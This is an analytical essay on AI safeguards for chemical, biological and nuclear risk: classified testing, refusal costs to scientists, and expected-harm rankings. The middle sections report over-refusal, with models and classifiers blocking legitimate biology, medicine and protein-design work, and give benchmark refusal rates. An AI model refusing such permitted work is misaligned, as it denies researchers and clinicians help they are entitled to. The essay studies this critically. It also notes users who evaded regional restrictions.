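The dispute made it uncertain whether the nuclear tests would continue, although it was unrelated to how well they worked. Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its own thresholds at about the same time. Neither its scaling policy nor a secure government arrangement now guarantees that somebody will test each new Claude model for nuclear uplift.

Cooperation on other secret tests continued. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes tests of government computer security. It also covers an executive order that lets officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest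 models. In response, Anthropic switched them off for everyone, and it has since released newer ones. A developer that has been through this might hesitate to volunteer a model for nuclear tests, though refusing could damage its relations with the government.

### Whether secrecy makes company precautions unnecessary

One view is that nuclear secrecy already provides most of the protection an AI safeguard would. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and describes Anthropic's promise as security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Proponents can add that spreading secrets is punishable by prison under the Act, and that a novice would still have no fissile material.

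Khlaaf is probably right about details that exist only in classified documents, such as test measurements. Her argument is weaker for ideas that a clever reader can work out, as Morland, Phillips and the Nth Country physicists did. Models have also become much better at scientific reasoning since she made the argument, and one that can prove open conjectures in mathematics may not need to have read a secret to work it out.

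The law is also a poor substitute for monitoring. The government stopped Morland's article for a time because the magazine had sent officials a copy. A chatbot answers in private, so officials would not know of an answer they needed to stop unless the developer monitored conversations.

Secrecy could also be a reason for more caution, because it hides the evidence a developer would need before relaxing its safeguards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model gives a government real help with nuclear weapons. An unclassified test that would detect such help half the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance falls only to about 5 per cent (0.05 / 0.95). If a classified test that would detect it 95 per cent of the time, also without false alarms, found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent (0.005 / 0.905). When the possible loss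 is a nuclear explosion, 5 per cent may still be far too high.

Nuclear secrecy makes it almost impossible to apply the same standard of evidence to all four types of weapon. If developers must prove uplift before they designate a model as a nuclear risk, a company working alone may never do so, because it can't run the decisive test. If they must act whenever they cannot rule uplift out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, they may have to designate every advanced model because they can't run that test. In both cases, the outcome depends almost entirely on who may see the evidence rather than on the model.

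Officials could avoid part of this problem by publishing a verdict without the details, for example that a model gave no important help beyond public sources. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and offer a formal route to testing, because informal contacts may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. If an open-weight model failed, though, the verdict would show foreign governments which weights were worth keeping, so officials would have to test the model before the developer published them.

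## The cost of refusals to legitimate science and medicine

A developer that can't run a classified test of its model's nuclear knowledge could refuse every question about nuclear physics as a precaution, but nearly everyone it turned away would be a student, a doctor or an engineer. Chemistry and biology raise the same problem, because facts that could help an attacker also help people treat patients, develop drugs and run factories.

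### Who asks these questions

Organophosphate pesticides act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, so a doctor's question about treating a poisoned farm worker may resemble a question about sarin. One of the first chemotherapy drugs was a relative of mustard gas, and chemists still work with similar molecules. A safety officer at a waterworks needs to know how far a chlorine leak could spread, and a waste contractor needs to know which chemicals give off poisonous gas when mixed.

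Hospital physicists calculate radiotherapy doses, and nuclear medicine staff inject patients with radioactive tracers. Reactor engineers study what happens to fuel when cooling fails. A filter that reacted to words such as "caesium" or "enrichment" would catch much of this work.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

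The harm a refusal does depends on what else the person can use. A doctor can ring a poisons centre and a chemist can open a handbook, so they lose most where the model is much better than these alternatives. An attacker also gains most where the model is much better than the alternatives, so the harms and benefits of refusing tend to rise together as models improve.

Protein design shows how much science could lose if models refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. At those rates, a team seeking ten working proteins would need to test about 20 designs with the model and roughly 70 to 100 without it.

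Refusals are especially disruptive in automated research, where a model runs a long series of steps. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that a refusal at any step ends the whole process. If a model wrongly refused 2 per cent of steps at random, about a third of 20-step jobs would fail (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

### A thousand harmless requests for each malicious one

Suppose people send a model a billion requests, of which one in a million is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and almost a billion harmless ones. A classifier that catches every malicious request but wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will block about a million harmless requests, or 1,000 for each malicious one it catches.

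In general, let *m* be the share of requests that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Then

harmless requests blocked per malicious request caught = *f* × (1 − *m*) / (*s* × *m*).

If the classifier catches only 90 per cent of malicious requests, the figure rises from 1,000 to about 1,100. The figure drops to 100 if the classifier makes a tenth as many false alarms, or if malicious requests are ten times as common in the group being screened. Developers can't measure *m* directly, because they would have to know what their users intend.

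Blocking a thousand legitimate requests for each malicious one caught may still be worthwhile. If each false alarm costs $10, catching one malicious request costs $10,000. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the classifier is worth having when catching that request prevents at least 0.001 deaths on average. A 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping an attack that would kill 20 people meets that threshold, as does a one in a billion chance of stopping a pandemic that would kill a million.

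The $10 figure is a guess, and would be far too low if the refusal delayed a new drug. The calculation also has to account for attackers who rephrase the question or take it to another model, since blocking their request prevents nothing.

### What researchers have measured

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts. They wanted models to refuse 398 of these for ordinary users and answer the other 144. Many of the harmless prompts dealt with sensitive subjects, such as virology and the history of bioweapons.

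| Model | Dangerous or dual-use requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80% | 95–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6% | About 98% or more |

Most models rarely refused harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily protected models. The two that refused most often did so mainly on sensitive subjects rather than across biology in general. Claude models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

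The middle column covers 398 prompts that models were supposed to refuse, but 149 of them concerned research that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists. A model with a perfect score would therefore still block useful work unless its developer could recognise those scientists.

However, stronger safeguards don't always lead to more refusals of harmless requests. When the researchers retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 74 per cent of the dangerous or dual-use requests, up from 46 per cent, and its answers to harmless ones had barely changed.

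Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on protein-design tasks, changing only the target in each task, from a harmless human protein to one linked to a dangerous organism or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. The models that refused most often were not necessarily better at judging risk. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing the riskiest targets from the harmless ones, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at making this distinction than its predecessors and did not refuse more of the risky requests. Even the riskiest prompts in the main test described legitimate research, so refusing them was not clearly right.

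The two studies found very different refusal rates for Kimi K2.6. In the protein-design test, its rate was the highest, and so high that it must have refused more than 80 per cent of the harmless prompts, which made up a third of the total. In the larger biology test, it answered about 98 per cent or more of the harmless prompts and refused fewer than 30 per cent of the others. The prompts, hosting services and scoring all differed, and any of them could explain the gap. A refusal rate from a single test is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will refuse a scientist's requests.

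There is much less evidence from the other domains. Neither study covered chemistry, radiological material or nuclear engineering. Weidener and colleagues cite an older test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 per cent of prompts about controlled substances and a Mistral model tried to answer them all. That test was about illegal drugs more than weapons, and the models are long out of date. For nuclear questions, there is little evidence beyond Anthropic's small test of its own classifier.

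### Research that nobody could classify

Biologists have already run into refusals for work that may have been legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, published in September, in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support either medicine or biological weapons. The company did not accuse them of intending harm and, according to The New York Times, could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

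In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would help chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity. Chikungunya causes fever and severe pain, and no licensed drug treats it. The research might have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The work was planned at a military research institute, which added to Anthropic's concern.

In another case, Claude drafted an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The classifier also interfered little when two other researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons rather than to stop experts from working on new compounds.

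Anthropic banned the accounts involved. The users had evaded its regional restrictions on Claude, so it had grounds to act without proving what they intended. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The refusals had mixed benefits. A platform serving the chikungunya researchers began sending biology requests to more permissive models, and the research continued. A bird flu researcher ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave mostly clerical help.

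Some critics object to companies making these decisions at all. In ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says AI firms are in an uncomfortable position because they make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. If a government set the boundary instead, its officials would face the same uncertainty about what a scientist intends.

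### Ways to cut the cost

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. At launch, it reported that its safeguards on all subjects combined took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That average can hide a near-total block on one group. If biologists accounted for 3 per cent of sessions, Anthropic could have blocked all of those sessions and stayed below 5 per cent. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the treatment of biological, chemical and cybersecurity questions.

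Two months later Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that define harmless content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology interventions by about 85 per cent. In the invented example, a cut of that size would reduce the number of harmless requests blocked for each malicious one from 1,000 to 150, if the classifier still caught every malicious request. People asking about symptoms or test results benefited most. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, as well as some questions that were very probably harmless but close to the boundary.

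When Fable's classifier blocks a biology question, the system passes it to a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series, so the user still gets some help. How much the user loses depends on the gap between the models. On one protein-design test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, scored 82.6. A scientist and an attacker would both lose little from a gap that small, so the protection would depend mostly on the weaker model's own safeguards.

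Vetted access addresses the problem by identifying the user. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, Anthropic gives approved professionals a version of its top model with looser restrictions on biology. The programme started with a small set of US organisations. Life-science researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2, and by default Anthropic requires users to let it keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

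According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The programme offers an exemption to select institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and details of the proposed work.

If half of the wrongly blocked requests in the invented example came from people who could pass vetting, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to 500. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* also lists removing dangerous material from the training data as a safeguard. Access control has an advantage over removal because a developer can lift the restriction for a particular scientist.

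Vetting works best for people at well-known institutions. Students, independent researchers and small foreign laboratories will find it harder to qualify, and a programme for life scientists may not admit a waste contractor. Vetting also can't stop an insider with good credentials. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Whether chemical and nuclear refusals buy less safety

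One argument for relaxing the chemical and nuclear safeguards is that they prevent less harm than biological safeguards do for each legitimate user they block. In the nuclear case, this is a good reason to answer general questions about reactors or radiotherapy, but not to provide weapon designs, which hardly anyone needs for legitimate work.

Chemistry has many legitimate users, and a chemical attack would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic. But malicious requests may be more common in chemistry. Attackers in Binder's database used chemicals about eight times as often as biological agents. If malicious requests followed the same pattern and the two fields had equally many harmless ones, a ratio of 1,000 harmless requests to each malicious one in biology would correspond to about 120 to one in chemistry. Past attacks are only a rough guide to how common malicious requests are,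 since many of the attackers needed little technical help.

A developer would also struggle to relax its restrictions on chemistry without relaxing those on biology. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* places protein design and analytical chemistry in the same early stage of drug development, and in August Anthropic was still limiting researchers in both fields to its Opus models. Many medicines are small molecules that attach to a protein, so a single conversation can involve both sciences. If a developer loosened only the chemical classifier, the biological one might still block the conversation. If it loosened both for molecular design, requests for new toxins could get through. Industrial safety and waste disposal overlap much less with biology, so a developer could probably relax its rules there first.

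The breadth of a filter probably matters more than its domain. A narrow block on making nerve agents could prevent more harm per blocked user than a block on all of toxicology, even if biological weapons are more dangerous overall. Concern about refusing legitimate users therefore supports narrow chemical and nuclear filters better than it supports having none. To compare the domains properly, researchers would need to know how many harmless requests each filter blocks. Developers could estimate this by reviewing a sample of blocked requests and publish the results for each domain.

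## Frequent small attacks against rare large ones

Even if a developer knew exactly how many harmless requests each filter blocked, it would still have to estimate how much harm the filter prevents. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an attack by its severity. This tends to rank pandemics above chemical attacks, but nobody can measure the probabilities well, and people with different aims can use the same numbers to rank the risks in opposite orders.

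### What AI adds to expected deaths

The formula that Anterola and colleagues applied to biological weapons, which multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm, is a standard one for terrorism, according to Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. The part that AI adds is

extra expected deaths per year = *A* × Δ*p* × *D*,

where *A* is the number of attempts per year, Δ*p* is the rise in the chance of success because of AI, and *D* is the average number of deaths in a successful attack.

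In an invented example, ten groups a year attempt a chemical attack, and AI raises each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. This adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. If such an attack kills 50 people, AI adds one expected death a year. In the same example, someone tries to start a pandemic once every ten years, and AI raises the chance of success by 1 in 100,000. This adds one in a million to the yearly chance of a pandemic. If the pandemic kills 10 million people, AI adds ten expected deaths a year.

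The pandemic kills 200,000 times as many people as the chemical attack, so the chemical risk outweighs the biological one only if its added probability is more than 200,000 times as large. In the example it is 20,000 times as large, so the chemical risk counts for only a tenth as much as the pandemic, even though there is an 80 per cent chance of at least one such chemical attack in 80 years.

The formula keeps the number of attempts fixed, which may be wrong. Kempkey and colleagues think AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the success rate. They consider higher severity only a realistic possibility, because attackers still have to carry out the plan. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, there would be four times as many successful attacks. But Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of each change, so they don't supply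 numbers for the formula.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates one narrow risk, that an individual or a group of up to five people will start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti assumes an AI that enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps with a satisfactory attack plan. Without new defences, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their middle estimates of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

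All the CBRN attacks recorded in Binder's database together killed about 16 people a year. To match the 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's main estimate, AI would have to add about 750 times that toll through chemical attacks. Even the low end of Righetti's range for the AI scenario, 1,200 deaths a year, is 75 times the recorded toll.

That comparison makes the biological risk look much larger, but it sets a hypothetical AI against a historical record. Novices in the mid-2025 laboratory trial came nowhere near a 10-point improvement. The estimate applies only if newer models produce one, which they might.

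### When rare attacks dominate the average

Deaths per terrorist attack follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. Very large attacks are rare, but common enough to account for a large part of total deaths. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack. Adult heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, so adding the tallest person in the world to a crowd barely changes the crowd's average height.

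*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Death tolls of ten or more fit a power law, with the probability of a toll *x* proportional to *x*^−2.4. The probability that an attack kills at least *x* people is then proportional to *x*^−1.4, so each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll makes attacks about 25 times as rare (10^1.4 ≈ 25).

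On that curve, about 1 in 2,900 attacks with ten or more deaths would kill at least 3,000 people. There would be a 29 per cent chance of at least one that deadly among 1,000 such attacks. Clauset and Woodard tried several curves, allowed for uncertainty in each, and estimated the chance of at least one attack on this scale in the whole period at 11 to 35 per cent. They concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier.

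The exponent matters a great deal. The table extends the fitted curve to attacks of every size and compares it with a hypothetical weapon whose exponent is 1.5. It caps the death toll of any single attack with that weapon at 10 million, because with an exponent below 2 and no cap, the average death toll would be infinite.

| Deaths in the attack | Share of attacks, exponent 2.4 | Share of deaths, exponent 2.4 | Share of deaths, exponent 1.5 |
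|---|---|---|---|
| 10–99 | 96% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 100–999 | 3.8% | 24% | 0.7% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.15% | 9.5% | 2% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.006% | 6% | 97% |

If death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, the deadliest 4 per cent of attacks cause 40 per cent of the deaths, so the smaller attacks still kill more people in total. With an exponent of 1.5, the largest attacks cause almost all the deaths. A heavy tail therefore justifies putting biological risk first only if the probability of an attack falls slowly enough as the death toll rises.

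Nobody knows how slowly the frequency of biological attacks falls as their size increases, because there have been so few. Contagion is one reason to expect a heavier tail than for bombs. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how Japan caused a plague epidemic in China during the Second World War, and how the Soviet programme developed agents that were more virulent or harder to treat than natural ones. The paper found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to build a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence, but it argues that deterrence could give a state a reason to. Small groups can't yet do what the Soviet Union did, so this history is better evidence of how bad a biological attack could be than of how likely a lone attacker is to manage one.

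Clauset and Woodard warn that researchers have no model proven to predict large attacks, and that this is a particular problem for CBRN weapons. Their power law holds across guns, bombs, arson and knives, but it might not hold for a weapon that can spread by itself. A contribution to the *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also objected to predicting rare events from history alone. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard answered that the pattern is regular enough for small attacks to help researchers estimate the probability of large ones. That seems right for more attacks of a familiar kind, but records of bombings contain no information about how well a virus would spread.

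Skewed uncertainty creates a similar problem. The 14,000 deaths a year in Righetti's AI scenario is the median estimate in a range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is lognormal, a common assumption for skewed ranges, the mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. A developer that wants to minimise expected deaths should use the mean, even though most of it comes from the cases Righetti thinks least likely.

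### Objections to relying on this sum

The small probabilities are largely guesses. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, biosecurity experts gave a median probability of 1 per cent to human extinction from engineered pathogens, whereas forecasters with strong records gave 0.01 per cent. In a world of 8 billion people, those probabilities imply 80 million and 800,000 expected deaths. However, the experts expected fewer biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the other forecasters did, though more with at least 1,000.

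In the invented example, dividing the pandemic's probability by ten makes the two risks equal, and dividing it by a hundred makes the chemical risk much larger. A developer cannot determine from the available evidence which of those probabilities is right.

This uncertainty doesn't justify treating the probability as zero. If the true figure is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million, the average is about one in two million, which still gives five expected deaths. The higher figure accounts for almost all of that total, unless there is good reason to rule it out.

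Some forecasters also think the probability is much higher than one in a million. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That rise of 1.2 percentage points is more than half of the invented 2 per cent for chemistry, and each epidemic would kill at least 2,000 times as many people as the chemical attack.

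Another objection is that people can learn from frequent events. After each chemical attack or failed plot, investigators can find out whether the attacker used AI and what went wrong, and developers can adjust their filters. Estimates of pandemic risk are much harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts of a laboratory trial with its results, so participants could see who had been right. Participants also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion, and their answers varied widely. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, forecasts of 0.1 per cent and 3 per cent will both look reasonable.

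But even if an attack has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, developers would learn slowly, because there is only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one in ten years. They would learn mostly from failed plots and much smaller attacks. Developers can't wait for a pandemic to learn from, because the first could kill millions of people. The difficulty of learning is a good reason to spend more on laboratory trials and monitoring, but not to give biological risk a lower priority.

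Death tolls also don't measure how people react. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, yet Bergen writes in the CTC Sentinel that they greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet. Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to mandatory surveillance, direct regulation of safety filters and limits on distributing models. He sees these mainly as harms, because they could slow American AI companies. But some of them might be good policy, so not every new regulation should count as damage.

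The expected-harm formula can include disruption if someone assigns it a dollar value. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or $8.3 million per death. At that rate, a chemical attack that killed 50 people and caused $3.75 billion in disruption would be as bad as 500 deaths, and the two risks in the example would be equal. A pandemic causes disruption too, but a loss of $10 trillion would add only 12 per cent to the harm of 10 million deaths. Including disruption therefore strengthens the case for chemical precautions considerably.

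The remaining objection is about justice. California and New York treat an attack with just over 50 casualties as catastrophic, and many people would think it wrong for a company to neglect a probable massacre because a pandemic has slightly higher expected harm. Hersman and Nelson argue in TIME that "lesser" threats could still kill many people and devastate communities. A company whose model had helped the killer would find it hard to justify that neglect to the victims' families by citing an expected-value calculation.

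But the people who would die in a pandemic have an equal claim to protection. In the example, someone who doesn't know where an attack will happen is ten times as likely to die from the pandemic as from the chemical attack. The argument from justice shows that a developer mustn't ignore chemical attacks, but not that these attacks should come first.

### What forecasters expect to happen first

The first AI disaster may not involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters with strong records said 70 per cent, and the public said 35 per cent. Both the experts and these forecasters thought that, if such an event happens,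 there is an even chance it will come by 2035 and a one in four chance it will come by 2031.

Respondents most often expected the damage to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The survey's minimum level of damage is a hundred times California's, so a question with California's figures would probably have drawn higher estimates.

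*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, the Belfer Center paper by Casper and colleagues, covers only deliberate attacks. It describes how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, sketches two hypothetical cases, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. These predictions are useful because a developer can check its assumptions against them after an attack, which it can't do with a one-in-a-million estimate.

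Past attacks suggest that the first AI-assisted chemical or biological attack would probably be chemical. Attackers in Binder's database used chemicals about eight times as often as biological agents, so if AI helped both kinds of attacker equally, the first such attack would have about an 89 per cent chance of being chemical. But AI might not help them equally, since it could help more where expertise is the main obstacle.

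CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) notes that most terrorist groups innovate little and keep to methods that work. It predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. This is a reason to expect small attacks with familiar weapons first, but it is weak evidence about the largest risk, which depends on the unusual group that does innovate, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

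Experts can therefore expect a chemical attack first and still worry more about biological attacks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes dangerous AI capabilities in general as low-probability, high-impact risks. Forecasting which kind of attack will come first helps governments prepare for the next few years, but it is little help in estimating how many people each kind would kill over several decades.

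### How the ranking depends on the aim

The next table extends the invented example to all four weapons. The radiological attack kills nobody but costs $5 billion to clean up. The nuclear attack is a single explosion with no retaliation.

| | Added yearly chance | Harm if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Rank by expected deaths | Rank by chance of passing California's floor | Rank by worst outcome |
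|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 2% | 50 deaths and some serious injuries | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pandemic | 1 in 1 million | 10 million deaths | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Radiological | 0.5% | $5 billion | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 deaths | 0.01 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A developer that wants to minimise expected deaths puts the pandemic first. If it wants to avoid any attack above California's floor, it puts chemical weapons first and radiological weapons second, because only the chance of passing the floor matters. A developer that wants to avoid the worst outcome puts pandemics first and nuclear weapons second, though nuclear weapons could come first in that ranking if the nuclear explosion started a war between major powers.

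Each aim causes problems when used alone. A developer that guarded only against the pandemic would have a 99.99 per cent chance of preventing nothing over a century, while the chemical attack it ignored would have an 87 per cent chance of happening at least once in that time. A developer concerned only with the legal floor would ignore how far an attack exceeded it. A developer that considered only the worst outcome would have no reason to stop adding precautions, since people can imagine a catastrophic use for almost any scientific knowledge. It would need to exclude possibilities below some probability, and its policy would then depend on the same guesses as the expected-deaths calculation.

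A more sensible policy combines two of these aims. The developer first keeps the chance of an attack that exceeds the legal floor under a fixed limit, then spends its remaining effort where it prevents the most expected deaths. Google's two levels of severity could support this policy. The limit matters because a chemical safeguard can be worth having even if biology ranks higher. At $10 million per death prevented, a safeguard that removed all the chemical risk in the example would be worth $10 million a year, which may well exceed the cost of a narrow filter.

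The ranking depends on how much weight the size of a disaster gets. Comparing expected deaths treats one disaster that kills 10 million people as exactly as bad as 200,000 disasters that kill 50 each. Someone who thinks a pandemic also threatens the institutions that help people recover would give it more weight than that, which would put biology further ahead. But giving each additional death in a disaster slightly less weight could put chemistry first. In the example, this happens if doubling the number of deaths makes a disaster less than about 1.75 times as bad. A developer that chose this weighting and protected only against the chemical attack would accept nine more expected deaths a year than if it had protected only against the pandemic.
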